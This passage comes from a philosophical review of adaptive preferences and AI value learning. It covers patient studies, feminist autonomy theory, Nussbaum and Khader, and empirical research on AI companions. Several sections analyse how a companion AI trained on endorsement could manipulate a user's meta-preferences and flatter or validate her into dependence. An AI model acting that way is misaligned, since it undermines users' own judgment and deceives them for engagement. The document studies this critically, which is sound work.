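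Errors in memory explain little of the gap. Patients recalled their week accurately, while healthy people remembered theirs as somewhat worse than they had reported at the time. This may lead healthy people to underrate other people's lives too, but the effect is much smaller than the error in their forecasts. The gap also doesn't seem to come from an unusually cheerful sample. Only 35 percent of eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined reported a similar average mood on a questionnaire.

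Scale recalibration is harder to rule out, since illness may have lowered the patients' standards. *It must be awful for them* found that raters' own health affects how they distinguish milder conditions from more severe ones. But Riis and colleagues doubt that this explains their result. Earlier work by several of them found that the gap between patients and non-patients grew when the scale had clearly defined points. If vague wording had caused the gap, it should have shrunk. Their study also lacked measurements from before the patients fell ill, so they inferred adaptation from the similarity between the groups.

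The study is good evidence that healthy people are poor judges of how dialysis feels. It is weaker evidence about what patients value, since, as Riis and colleagues point out, people also care about meaning, achievement and identity, which may have little to do with mood. Trusting the patients is also complicated, because their moods suggest that kidney disease reduced their happiness only slightly, but they believed it had reduced it a lot.

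### People who have known both states

If patients rate a condition higher because they know what it is like, people who used to have it should agree with them. In *Misremembering colostomies?*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 567 members of the general public and 195 people who had had a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Surgeons had later restored normal bowel function in 100 of the colostomy patients by reversing the operation.

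The survey used a time trade-off, which measures how much lifetime someone would give up to avoid a condition. A person who thinks ten years with a colostomy are worth eight in full health gives life with a colostomy a value of 0.8. Former patients gave much lower values than current patients, and about the same values as the public. The gap between former and current patients is hard to explain by differences in how they understand words like "pleasant", because they answered in years.

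Smith and colleagues suspect that the former patients relied on a theory of how a colostomy must have affected them, a problem Frederick and Loewenstein warned about. Healthy people may use much the same theory. Some evidence from spine surgery fits their suspicion. *A Narrative Literature Review of Bias in Collecting Patient Reported Outcomes Measures* describes two studies in which patients, a year after surgery, remembered their earlier condition as worse than they had rated it at the time. But it also cites a review that reached a different conclusion about such memories.

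As with the knee patients, faulty memory and a changed standard can be hard to tell apart. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of Bill, a hypothetical patient who rates his health 5 out of 10 six months after prostate surgery. Looking back, he would rate his health six months ago a 9, but his file shows he rated it a 3 at the time. He has forgotten how anxious he was, and he didn't know then how bad his symptoms could get. His score has risen by two points or fallen by four, depending on which earlier rating his doctor uses.

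The colostomy result has other possible explanations. The former patients were different people from the current ones, and some may have expected a reversal all along, which would have given them less reason to adapt. Or perhaps the former patients remember life with a colostomy well enough and value it less now that they have something better. In that case, the current patients no longer appreciate what they are missing.

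So people who have known both states are not automatically the best judges. But their cases show that the adapted judgment can disappear along with the condition, which would be surprising if that judgment consisted only of knowledge gained from experience. To find out which judgment to trust, researchers would need to follow the same people through both states and compare their memories with ratings they made at the time. This would be fairly easy for a companion app. If Mara quit and later remembered her evenings with the AI as empty, her nightly ratings would show whether they had felt empty to her then.

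### Losses that keep hurting

In two national panel studies, the psychologist Richard Lucas found less adaptation to disability than the dialysis study might suggest. One followed 679 people for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, and the other followed 272 people for shorter periods. Happiness fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations when people became disabled, and it recovered little afterwards.

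Poor forecasting and faulty memory can't explain these figures, because people rated their lives as they went along. A change in standards probably can't either. If disabled people had lowered their standards, their later ratings would be too high, and the real fall would be larger than the figures show.

It isn't clear why Lucas found lasting losses when Riis and colleagues found almost none. One study asked about life as a whole and the other about passing moods, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since the dialysis patients' overall life satisfaction also came close to that of the healthy group. Perhaps many disabilities are harder to live with than dialysis. Lucas also compared people with their own earlier selves, which can reveal losses that a comparison between groups misses. His data don't refute Barnes, though, because disability can bring unemployment, poverty and bad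 treatment by others, and a fall in happiness may reflect these more than the disability itself.

People also differ widely around the average. *Life satisfaction 18 months and 10 years following spinal cord injury* followed patients in New Zealand, of whom 67 percent were satisfied with life after 18 months and 78 percent after ten years. *Personality prior to disability determines adaptation* (2011) examined 307 people who became disabled during a four-year period. After four years of disability, moderately agreeable people were 0.32 standard deviations more satisfied than moderately disagreeable ones. Two people with the same injury and the same values could therefore report different levels of contentment because one is more agreeable.

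These results are a reason for a value learner not to discount disabled people's reports of contentment across the board. Many people whose lives have got worse keep saying so for years. A system that assumed every answer left out a loss would count the loss twice for people who had already reported it.

### Glad afterwards

Even if adapted people are right about how they feel, the choice that led to their situation may have been a bad one. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a decision between working on a paper and going to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works tonight, and concludes that she should work, which seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason in the same way. If she has the child, she will love it and reasonably be glad it exists, but she should still wait.

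The fourteen-year-old would be glad either way, since if she waited she would love the child she had later. Harman thinks this doesn't fully explain why the argument fails. People who expect to be glad either way often say they can't go wrong, but the fourteen-year-old can go wrong. Asking which choice would make her *more* glad doesn't help either. Harman describes a mother of four who is barely making ends meet and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. If she had the child, she would be intensely glad of it, but if she didn't, she would feel only a milder satisfaction at having been prudent.

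Harman says the argument depends on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if someone reasonably expects to have a reasonable preference later, and expects to be no worse placed to judge by then, she should have that preference now. Harman argues that the principle is false because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves and who she has become. For example, a young mother loves a particular child who did not exist for her to love before she conceived.

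Harman makes the same point about joining the Army Reserves. Someone who likes to challenge authority and doesn't mind being thought lazy may know that the army would make her tough and respectful, and glad to be that way, but that doesn't give her a reason to join.

Harman says that later gladness is usually a sign that a choice was a good one, but that several things can undermine this evidence. The gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. At least two of these could apply to Mara. The app's flattery may have misled her about her friends, and after a few years she might be unable to identify with a Mara who spent her evenings with them.

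This also answers part of the complaint about disrespect. Harman believes that deafness limits a person's life, and that parents should give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that helps deaf people perceive sound. But she doesn't think deaf adults who are glad to be deaf are making a mistake. Their gladness is reasonable, but it doesn't show what parents should choose for a baby whom deafness has not yet shaped. In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, Terlazzo (2018) similarly concludes that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone's well-being from the perspective of one time but not another.

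Harman (2015) does not reject adapted people as witnesses either. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, she argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what parents tell her. Harman considers the objection that parents will think of how glad they are that their own children exist. The woman would therefore do better to ask parents what their days are like than whether they are glad.

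One could resist Harman's argument by denying that such gladness is reasonable. The blog post *Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008) at first does this, claiming that preferences aim at the good even where love is involved. But this implies that parents are making a mistake if they don't wish their grown-up disabled child had been a very different person, which is hard to believe.

Howard (2015) gives a better reply in *Transforming Others*, agreeing that predicted gladness proves nothing by itself but arguing that the mistake is to consider only one possible future. Even Harman's decision about the film depends on a comparison, because she assumes she would have regretted going. If she could have seen an old friend instead, she might have been glad either way, and she couldn't have used her gladness to decide. Howard also thinks Harman's exceptions rule out too much. Parents who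 make a child take piano lessons hope she will become someone who loves music. Her later gladness seems relevant even though the lessons helped make her that person.

Howard's main example is a story about an old circus clown in Paris whose father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The old man blessed his father for it. By Harman's standards, his gladness is suspect, like that of a deaf man whose parents decided against an implant, because both men may be unable to identify with the people they would otherwise have been. Howard thinks the clown's gladness is also suspect because breaking his legs took away many of the lives he could have led, so nobody can tell whether he is glad or just making the best of what was left. A son with unbroken legs could be glad of them without raising that doubt. Howard doesn't think a similar comparison rules out either choice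 for the deaf child, because it isn't clear that the possibilities one choice closes are better than those it opens.

This reply suits a value learner, since Howard is asking what people may do on someone else's behalf. But it restores some of the importance that Dorsey denied to adaptation. It also requires comparing Mara's contentment with the app to the contentment she would have had without it. She can report the first but may misjudge the second, since the dialysis patients were badly wrong about how they would feel if they were healthy. The healthy people were no better at imagining life on dialysis. The system would do better to look at how people like Mara feel when they have never used such an app.

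## The view that meta-preferences adapt too, so an outside check is needed

Bruckner defends adapted preferences when people would endorse them on reflection, and Armstrong corrects feelings by asking what people think of them. Both assume that a person's judgment about a feeling can stay sound while the feeling adapts. Several feminist philosophers doubt this, because the circumstances that shape what someone wants often also shape what she thinks she ought to want. If they are right, at least part of the standard for judging her feelings has to come from outside her.

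### Standards from the same source

The philosopher Paul Benson describes an eighteen-year-old student who does well at college and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and body. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* suggests that she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance. If so, a value learner gains little by asking whether she approves of wanting another beauty treatment, since she will judge that desire by the same idea that produced it.

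Telling the student where the idea came from may not help either. Benson objected to Christman's 1991 test on the grounds that she probably would not have resisted the process that gave her the idea, even if she had been aware of it. Christman could exclude her answer if her education had left her unable to raise questions, but she reasons well about everything else.

Full information doesn't solve the problem of adapted meta-preferences. Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that the usual requirements of rationality do not exclude desires such as a woman's wish to be servile. Thomas Hill's example is a wife who moves to a new city for her husband's job and thinks her own friendships insignificant by comparison. Susan Babbitt argues that this wife would still choose deference if she had all the facts and could vividly imagine the alternatives, because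 she sees being inferior to men as part of who she is. A fully informed version of her would recommend more deference. Superson therefore adds the condition that the desire must be rational for someone who appreciates her equal worth. This would exclude servility, but only by relying on a value that the wife may not hold.

Natalie Stoljar's version of the argument draws on interviews with women who had free access to contraception, took risks with it and later had abortions. Some thought it unseemly for a woman to plan for sex, or believed that fertility made her worth marrying. Lee (2022) explains in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression* that Stoljar thinks these women would pass the usual tests of endorsement, coherence and self-knowledge. Yet they have internalised a false belief about their own worth, so they cannot see that it is false.

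Elizabeth Sperry objects that some of the women may have known that the standard was men's and not their own. In the 1960s, women had strong economic reasons to marry and had to deal with what men wanted. One interviewee had stopped using contraception simply because the responsibility kept her from enjoying sex. So an outsider who infers a distorted standard from someone's conduct faces the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, because the conduct also fits other explanations.

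Lee raises a different objection. On Stoljar's account, a man who beats his wife and respects himself for it lacks autonomy just as the women do, because he has also absorbed a false norm. Lee finds this implausible, given the advantages the man's social position brings him. The objection matters less for a value learner, which doesn't have to decide who is autonomous, because the man's self-respect and the student's shame can both be poor evidence.

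Most of these cases are invented or open to interpretation, but Amartya Sen cites a survey that found something similar, which Nussbaum describes in *Women and Human Development* (2000). In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, researchers near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Of the widowers, 45.6 percent called it "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 percent of the widows, although Indian widows tend to be particularly deprived of food and health care. The survey measured ratings of health rather than meta-preferences, and the widows may have used a different scale, but a widow who doesn't think she is ill has no reason to disown her contentment.

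### Mara gets used to herself

Asking the student a further question, such as whether she approves of judging herself by her looks, may not give a more reliable answer. If she learned that standard from the same magazines and friends, she will probably approve of it too. Her levels all agree, unlike Mara's, which kept contradicting one another in the earlier regress. That agreement looks like certainty but may only reflect a single influence.

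Mara's meta-preference could adapt more gradually. When she wished she enjoyed the AI less, a multiplier of 0.5 lowered her rating of it from 7 to 3.5, below the 4 she gave her friends. Suppose she gets used to being someone who talks to a machine every night, and the multiplier rises by 0.05 a month.

| Months later | Multiplier | Corrected rating of the AI | Rating of her friends |
|---|---|---|---|
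| 0 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 3.85 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.20 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 5.60 | 4 |

The AI moves ahead in the ranking after two months, while Mara still disowns two-fifths of her enjoyment. Neither of her original ratings has changed. By the sixth month, the correction still lowers the AI's score but no longer affects the ranking. A system that asked for her opinion every month would treat this as new information about her values, and it might be. She may have decided that her old embarrassment was snobbery, but she might say the same thing if she had only got used to the evenings.

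### When endorsement earns the reward

The app may also help bring about her acceptance. Suppose the company wants to respect Mara's meta-preferences, so it trains the AI to maximise her corrected rating, which starts at 3.5. Raising her raw rating from 7 to 8 by making the evenings more enjoyable would add 0.5, but raising her multiplier from 0.5 to 0.8 by making her more comfortable with them would add 2.1. Training would therefore favour replies that reconcile her to the app, perhaps by mentioning how many thoughtful people prefer this sort of company. The same incentive led Carroll and colleagues' system to convert Bob, except that here it acts on what Mara thinks of her feelings.

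People have responded to a similar incentive. Nussbaum quotes John Stuart Mill's argument that men wanted in a wife "not a forced slave but a willing one", and so used education to teach women that the ideal woman was submissive. If endorsement were the measure, this arrangement would score better than one that relied on fear.

### Not everything adapts at once

One reply is that some judgments adapt more slowly than others. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values, which tend to last. If Mara's feelings adapt within a month but her idea of a good friend takes years to change, a system could use that idea to correct her feelings in the meantime.

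But a standard that changes slowly isn't necessarily sound. The student may have absorbed hers throughout childhood, and it may be the last thing about her to change. A person can also keep a value but start applying it differently. Mara might always value friendship and still come to count the AI as a friend.

Sometimes a person's beliefs about what she must accept adapt while her feelings don't. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with an abusive husband. Vasanti always found the abuse painful and bad, but she thought women had to put up with it. A system that let her acceptance outweigh her pain would have discounted the better evidence. Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln, strongly defended her bodily integrity but accepted doing heavier work than men for less pay. The philosopher Serene Khader thinks such unevenness is typical. According to a review of her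 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that oppressed people fail to want their own good only in some respects, so outsiders can build on the ways they already resist.

Andrea Westlund suggests looking at how a person responds to criticism. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position, but only one is prepared to answer people who challenge it. Westlund counts that woman as self-governing even if the critics never convince her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who has thoroughly absorbed an oppressive norm may be very good at defending it.

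A system may not need any fully unadapted judge, as long as its judges make partly different mistakes. Suppose it averages $n$ judgments whose errors each have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlate with one another by $\rho$. The variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If Mara's own levels of reflection correlate at 0.9, averaging four of them removes only 7.5 percent of the variance. Averaging four sources that correlate at 0.3 would remove more than half. Those sources might be her old diary, a friend's opinion, her mood on nights when the app is down, and reports from people who have quit.

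This is a good reason to look for varied evidence before adding levels, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the sources share. If the student's mother, friends and diary all reflect the belief that looks measure worth, consulting them will only make the system more confident.

### Limits on influence

Another approach is to restrict how far a system may change the person who judges it. In Kanwal and Tran's model, the system cannot observe a person's true well-being over a whole course of events, $\tau$, so it acts on an estimate. It may use only policies that meet five constraints. Kanwal and Tran call these "meta-preferences", but designers impose them whether or not Mara shares them.

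| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her layers of preference, added up over time, stays within a tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she would not much prefer a readily available alternative to what happened |
| Bounded influence | The system moves her preferences only a limited distance from a baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow, on average |
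| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

Reflective endorsement has the most direct bearing on adaptation. Let $\theta_T$ be the person's preferences at the end, and let $D_{\text{refl}}$ measure how dissatisfied she would then be with what happened. The constraint is

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{refl}},$$

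where $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. A system can satisfy this by giving Mara a month that she has reason to approve of, or by turning her into someone who approves of the month she had.

Suppose dissatisfaction is the number of points by which Mara rates evenings with her friends above evenings with the AI, and the tolerance is 1. Before the app, she gave her friends 8 and the AI 2, so by her standards then, the month fails with a score of 6. Afterwards she gives them 4 and 7, so the same month passes. Kanwal and Tran say they chose a single end point for simplicity, and that designers could instead require endorsement over a window of time. A window would help only if it included some of Mara's judgments from before she adapted.

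Bounded influence can catch some of what this misses. Write $\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi}$ for the preferences she can be expected to have at step $t$ under the system's policy $\pi$, and $\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi_0}$ for those she would have under a reference policy $\pi_0$. The gap between them, by some measure of distance $d$, is

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\bar\theta_t^{\,\pi},\ \bar\theta_t^{\,\pi_0}\big).$$

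There are two limits, a total budget $B$ and a cap $\delta_{\max}$ on each step:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \leq B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \leq \delta_{\max}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

Suppose Mara's multiplier represents her preferences, and it would have stayed at 0.5 under the baseline. Its monthly gap from the baseline grows from 0.05 to 0.30 over six months, for a total of 1.05. A budget of 0.5 would run out after four months, even if Mara were happy with the change.

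The formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran intend. The cap is supposed to limit the speed of change, but $\Delta_\theta$ measures the distance from the baseline at a given moment. A cap of 0.1 would forbid Mara's drift in the third month, but also the same drift spread over ten years. Any lasting change counts again at every step, so even a tiny one eventually exhausts the budget. Because the formula compares averages, it might register no influence from a system that was equally likely to make Mara dependent on chatbots or to put her off them.

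The formulas also don't include whether the person asked to change. A smoker who wants an AI to help her quit could face the same limit as a smoker whom the AI is persuading to smoke more. Restricting help in this way is an unusual kind of paternalism, because it doesn't rely on a judgment about what is good for her.

Kanwal and Tran concede a more basic problem. A baseline of no intervention works for preventing manipulation, but it fails when someone's current course includes harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence, and protecting their agency may then require intervention. For Benson's student, the baseline is that she goes on judging herself by her looks for years, and a system that helped her question this would use up its budget. Epistemic integrity wouldn't help her either, because Kanwal and Tran limit it to factual errors and exclude moral disagreement.

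They accept that designers must then also commit to a view about which changes count as improvements. Their paper leaves the budget, the cap and the baseline open, so whoever chooses these decides how much Mara may change and what that change is measured against. A company that chose a rival's equally flattering app as the baseline could report that its own app had almost no influence on her.

### Nussbaum's list

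Nussbaum does say which changes count as improvements. She accepts some adaptation, since a child who stops wanting to fly like a bird is probably better off. She objects when people adjust to lacking something they have a right to. She therefore lists central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be whatever else they want from life, such as being literate and having political liberties. When a society chooses its basic principles, she would count a habitual preference for having an item on the list but not an equally habitual preference for going without it.

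This check holds no matter how used to illiteracy people become. But Nussbaum designed it for constitutions, and it settles little about how one person should spend her evenings. At most, it would protect Mara's ability to have close relationships, without requiring her to use that ability. As long as her friends would welcome her back, the list gives no reason to rank them above the AI. If the app had driven them all away, her contentment would not excuse that.

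Nussbaum's main answer to the charge of paternalism is that her list protects people's abilities without requiring them to use those abilities. Terlazzo (2014) replies in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that this avoids coercion but not disrespect. A state that adopts the list still refuses to recognise the value of preferences that conflict with it, even when they express someone's considered view of a good life.

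Nussbaum justifies the list by starting from intuitions about what a life worthy of human dignity requires and testing them against rival theories. She revised the list after cross-cultural academic discussions and meetings of women's groups, and she thinks it matters that people would choose it when nobody intimidates them. Desires therefore support the list only if they formed under conditions that already reflect values such as equal dignity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports that the philosopher Alison Jaggar criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power.

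Nussbaum's best evidence comes from a desert area in Andhra Pradesh, where she spoke to severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards, they demanded clean water and a health visitor, and would not have chosen to go back.

A sceptic could say that the programme changed the women's standards and then benefited from their approval, much as the app did with Mara. But the women had lived under both conditions, and malnutrition harms people whatever they think of it. We have few such facts for judging whether a chatbot is good company.

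### Khader's deliberation

Khader wants a check that depends less on a list drawn up in advance. She defines a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that do not support flourishing, and if people might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. She keeps flourishing deliberately vague, and outsiders work out the details with the people they hope to help.

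Khader also warns outsiders against three mistakes, all of which they could make about Mara. They might think Mara prefers the AI when her friends have moved away and she is making the best of it. They might overlook a trade-off, as in Khader's example of a woman who risks HIV to avoid angering the husband she depends on for money and safety. Or they might mistake an unfamiliar way of living for deprivation, when Mara simply needs little company.

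This seems a better way to approach Mara than a list. She could spend some good evenings with her friends, talk over what she has been missing, and then decide. If she still preferred the AI, that would be some evidence that her preference was not adaptive in Khader's sense. It would not be conclusive, because a deeply adapted person might also keep her preference, and a skilful interviewer might persuade an unadapted person to change hers. The company that sells the app would be a poor choice to run the conversation.

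Khader thinks working out the aims together answers the charge of paternalism, provided people want to flourish. She admits that people who don't want to are difficult cases for her. Terlazzo extends her criticism to Khader because outsiders still begin with a view, however vague, of what is good for the other person.

### Judging the companion instead

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* applies the outside check to the AI system rather than the person. It argues that when preferences adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old, so neither set is a good target for alignment. Designers should instead hold each system to the standards of its social role. A good assistant admits that it is uncertain what a person wants, helps her make hard choices without making them for her, lets her values grow without manipulating them, and respects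 other people's interests.

This approach does not require establishing whether Mara's 7 is genuine. A good companion would not take her side in every quarrel with her friends, however much she enjoyed it, and this rule would still apply after she got used to flattery. The rule may override her wish to be flattered, but it leaves her free to spend her evenings as she chooses.

It is hard to decide what the role requires. The paper proposes that values should change only in "normatively acceptable" ways, and leaves each system's stakeholders to negotiate what those are. If they can't agree, designers could use the norms the stakeholders *would* agree on, but someone has to predict those norms.

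The paper also acknowledges that many social norms are oppressive. Hill's deferential wife lived up to a role that many people approved of. If most of those who negotiate the standards for AI companions already use or sell them, the standards could adapt along with the users. For judgments about harm, the paper suggests giving priority to the people most directly affected, partly because they often know more about it. With companion apps, the people most affected would include contented users like Mara and the friends they have stopped calling.

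## Do meta-preferences change along with feelings?

The monthly rise in Mara's multiplier is hypothetical. The case for correcting feelings with meta-preferences depends on whether real people come to accept feelings they once disowned, which is an empirical question.

A survey about AI companions could record a feeling ("I enjoyed talking to it tonight"), a desire ("I want to talk to it tomorrow"), or a judgment about a desire ("I wish I didn't want to"). Only the judgment is a meta-preference. Researchers have recently run large experiments on how AI companions change feelings and desires, but they didn't ask about these judgments, so the evidence on meta-preferences is indirect.

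### Liking it less and wanting it more

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing a machine he no longer enjoys. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether wanting can also outlast liking when an AI tries to befriend people.

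They used Llama 3.1, an openly available language model, and a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that pushes its replies in a chosen direction. By varying the strength of the adjustment, they made five versions of the model. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and described experiences it had never had.

In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person both a version and a topic, which was either their emotional life or government policy. In a second trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

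At the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from ratings of the cold versions, which rose by 0.19 points a session. These changes in feeling were fairly small. People found the warm and cold versions almost equally helpful, and the slight difference did not change over the month.

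Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, people rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Agreement rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster for warmer versions of the AI, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues treat this sadness as a sign of wanting, but it is also a feeling. A value learner that relied on emotional signals would therefore have received conflicting ones, because people became less engaged by the conversations but sadder to see them end.

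In the clearest measure of desire, taken at the end of the month, people who had used the warm versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who had used the cold ones. A single session had no detectable effect on this rating a month later. When the researchers grouped people by how their answers had changed, 23 percent had come to want the AI more but like it less, while 45 percent had come to want and like it more. Using standard questionnaires on mood, loneliness and social contact, the researchers found no benefit from a month with the warm versions.

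None of the survey items measured how people judged their own desires. People rated whether they wished they could talk to the AI between sessions, but that is a desire for more conversation, not a preference about which desires to have. Someone who expects to seek out an AI companion could be pleased or dismayed about it, like Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts, and would give the same answer either way.

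The trial suggests how such a judgment might change indirectly. Mara may wish she enjoyed the AI less because she thinks of it as a mere tool. The warm versions moved people 14 points towards seeing their AI as a friend and raised their belief that AI systems are really conscious by about 5 points, though a single session had no detectable effect on the belief about consciousness. If Mara's beliefs changed in this way, her reason for disowning the evenings would weaken, and her wish might weaken with it. The trials took place in spring 2025 with a model much less capable than today's, so the effects could now be larger or smaller.

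### People who would rather have had a human

Mara chose her app, but Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, also studied people who got an AI when they had asked for a person. They surveyed 250 people, then ran two experiments with about 850 people each. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned them one or the other at random, whatever their answer, and gave them five minutes to talk by text.

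Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a person. Preference for the AI also grew among people who had originally asked for a human. They found the AI no more empathetic or enjoyable than other participants found their human partners, though they were somewhat more satisfied with the conversation. Only people who had asked for the AI rated it clearly above a human. So the desire for an AI could grow without much extra pleasure, as it did for some people in the four-week trial.

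These answers came straight after one short chat, and the human alternative was a stranger. Shi and colleagues avoided both problems in a longer study with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick more than one answer, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

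| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The group with non-personal topics used ChatGPT just as regularly and hardly changed, so familiarity with the software can't explain the shift. But the study had no group without AI. The groups also differed more at the start than chance would usually produce, perhaps because the final analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

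Both the experiments and the longer study measured desires, and a change in desire isn't always adaptation. People who had asked for a human expected little emotional support from an AI. After five minutes with one, they rated its support about as highly as people who had asked for an AI had expected to rate it. Perhaps they had been wrong about AI and learned from the experience. People who asked for a human and got one received less support than they had expected. These results could fairly count as evidence for the view that adapted people are the best judges of their own lives.

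A less flattering explanation is that people may have come to prefer an AI because it validated their feelings. In the 28-day study, the more often ChatGPT told people that their feelings were valid, the more likely they were to prefer an AI at the end. This is only a correlation, and people who already leaned towards the AI may have told it more about their feelings. But it fits the worry about Mara's app, which she came to like partly because it agreed with her. Shi and colleagues did not ask people whether they approved of their new preference once they saw what had produced it. Their answers would help us choose between the two explanations.

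### When people don't notice a change

The approval ratings that people give AI systems in ordinary use are also emotional signals, and developers use such ratings in training. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, and a larger model graded the rest on the risk that Claude would distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that ought to express their own values. More than 95 percent of the larger model's grades were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare, and fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

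Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations in which users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had visibly acted against their own values or made moral judgments that weren't really theirs.

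The contrast comes largely from how the model identified these cases. People who adopt a false belief usually don't know that it is false, so they have no reason to complain, and most of those in the main sample went on believing. But the model often classified an action as out of character because the user said so. Some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs up. The model would not have counted people who felt the same regret a week later, or who never noticed that the message was unlike them.

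So the low ratings aren't evidence that regret reliably reveals when people have acted against their values. The high ratings are more informative, because they show that people can still approve after a serious mistake as long as they don't notice it. Both the ratings and the regret are feelings or expressions of feeling. "It wasn't me" comes close to what Christman means by alienation, but the speaker is disowning an action, not a desire. Sharma and colleagues also allow that some people may really want to defer to an AI. The ratings can't show whether those people are content to want this.

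Some heavy users seem to keep disowning their habit. One summary of conversations with severely dependent users describes people who returned to Claude compulsively even though they had said they meant to act independently. Kirk and colleagues cite a figure that half of Americans call themselves addicted to their phones, and most of those people have carried phones for years. If meta-preferences always changed to match habits, fewer people would still describe themselves this way. But Claude wrote these summaries, and Sharma and colleagues found that the summaries weren't always faithful to the conversations. Many people also call themselves addicted to something without really wishing to stop.

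### The same opinion 22 months later

People's general opinions about how AI should behave seem much steadier. In 2023, 1,500 people each wrote a few sentences on the principles that an AI model should always follow. About 22 months later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 of them for *PRISM-X* (2026) and showed them what they had written. 488 of the 530 (92 percent) agreed that it still represented their preferences.

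In the meantime, the share of them who used AI language models every day had risen from 5.3 to 32.3 percent, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4 to 2.1 percent. Designers who want to base systems on considered preferences could hope that these opinions stay fixed as people get used to AI.

The way the researchers asked probably favoured agreement. People saw the old text, knew it was their own, and said whether they still agreed with it. Disagreeing would have meant admitting to a change of mind, and many had asked for things like honesty and politeness, which few people would take back. When the researchers invited them to edit the text until it was right, 248 people changed it. Only 42 had not agreed with the old version, so at least 206 said it still represented them and then changed it. Some only corrected the spelling, but others added exceptions or dropped rules.

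The researchers also sorted what people wrote in their statements into 20 themes. Only one became significantly more common, the wish for guidance suited to the individual, which rose from 42.2 to 49.8 percent of people. These results may overstate stability because the 2025 statements were edited copies of the 2023 ones. A theme that someone no longer cared about would have stayed in unless they deleted it. It would have been better to have people write a new statement before they saw the old one.

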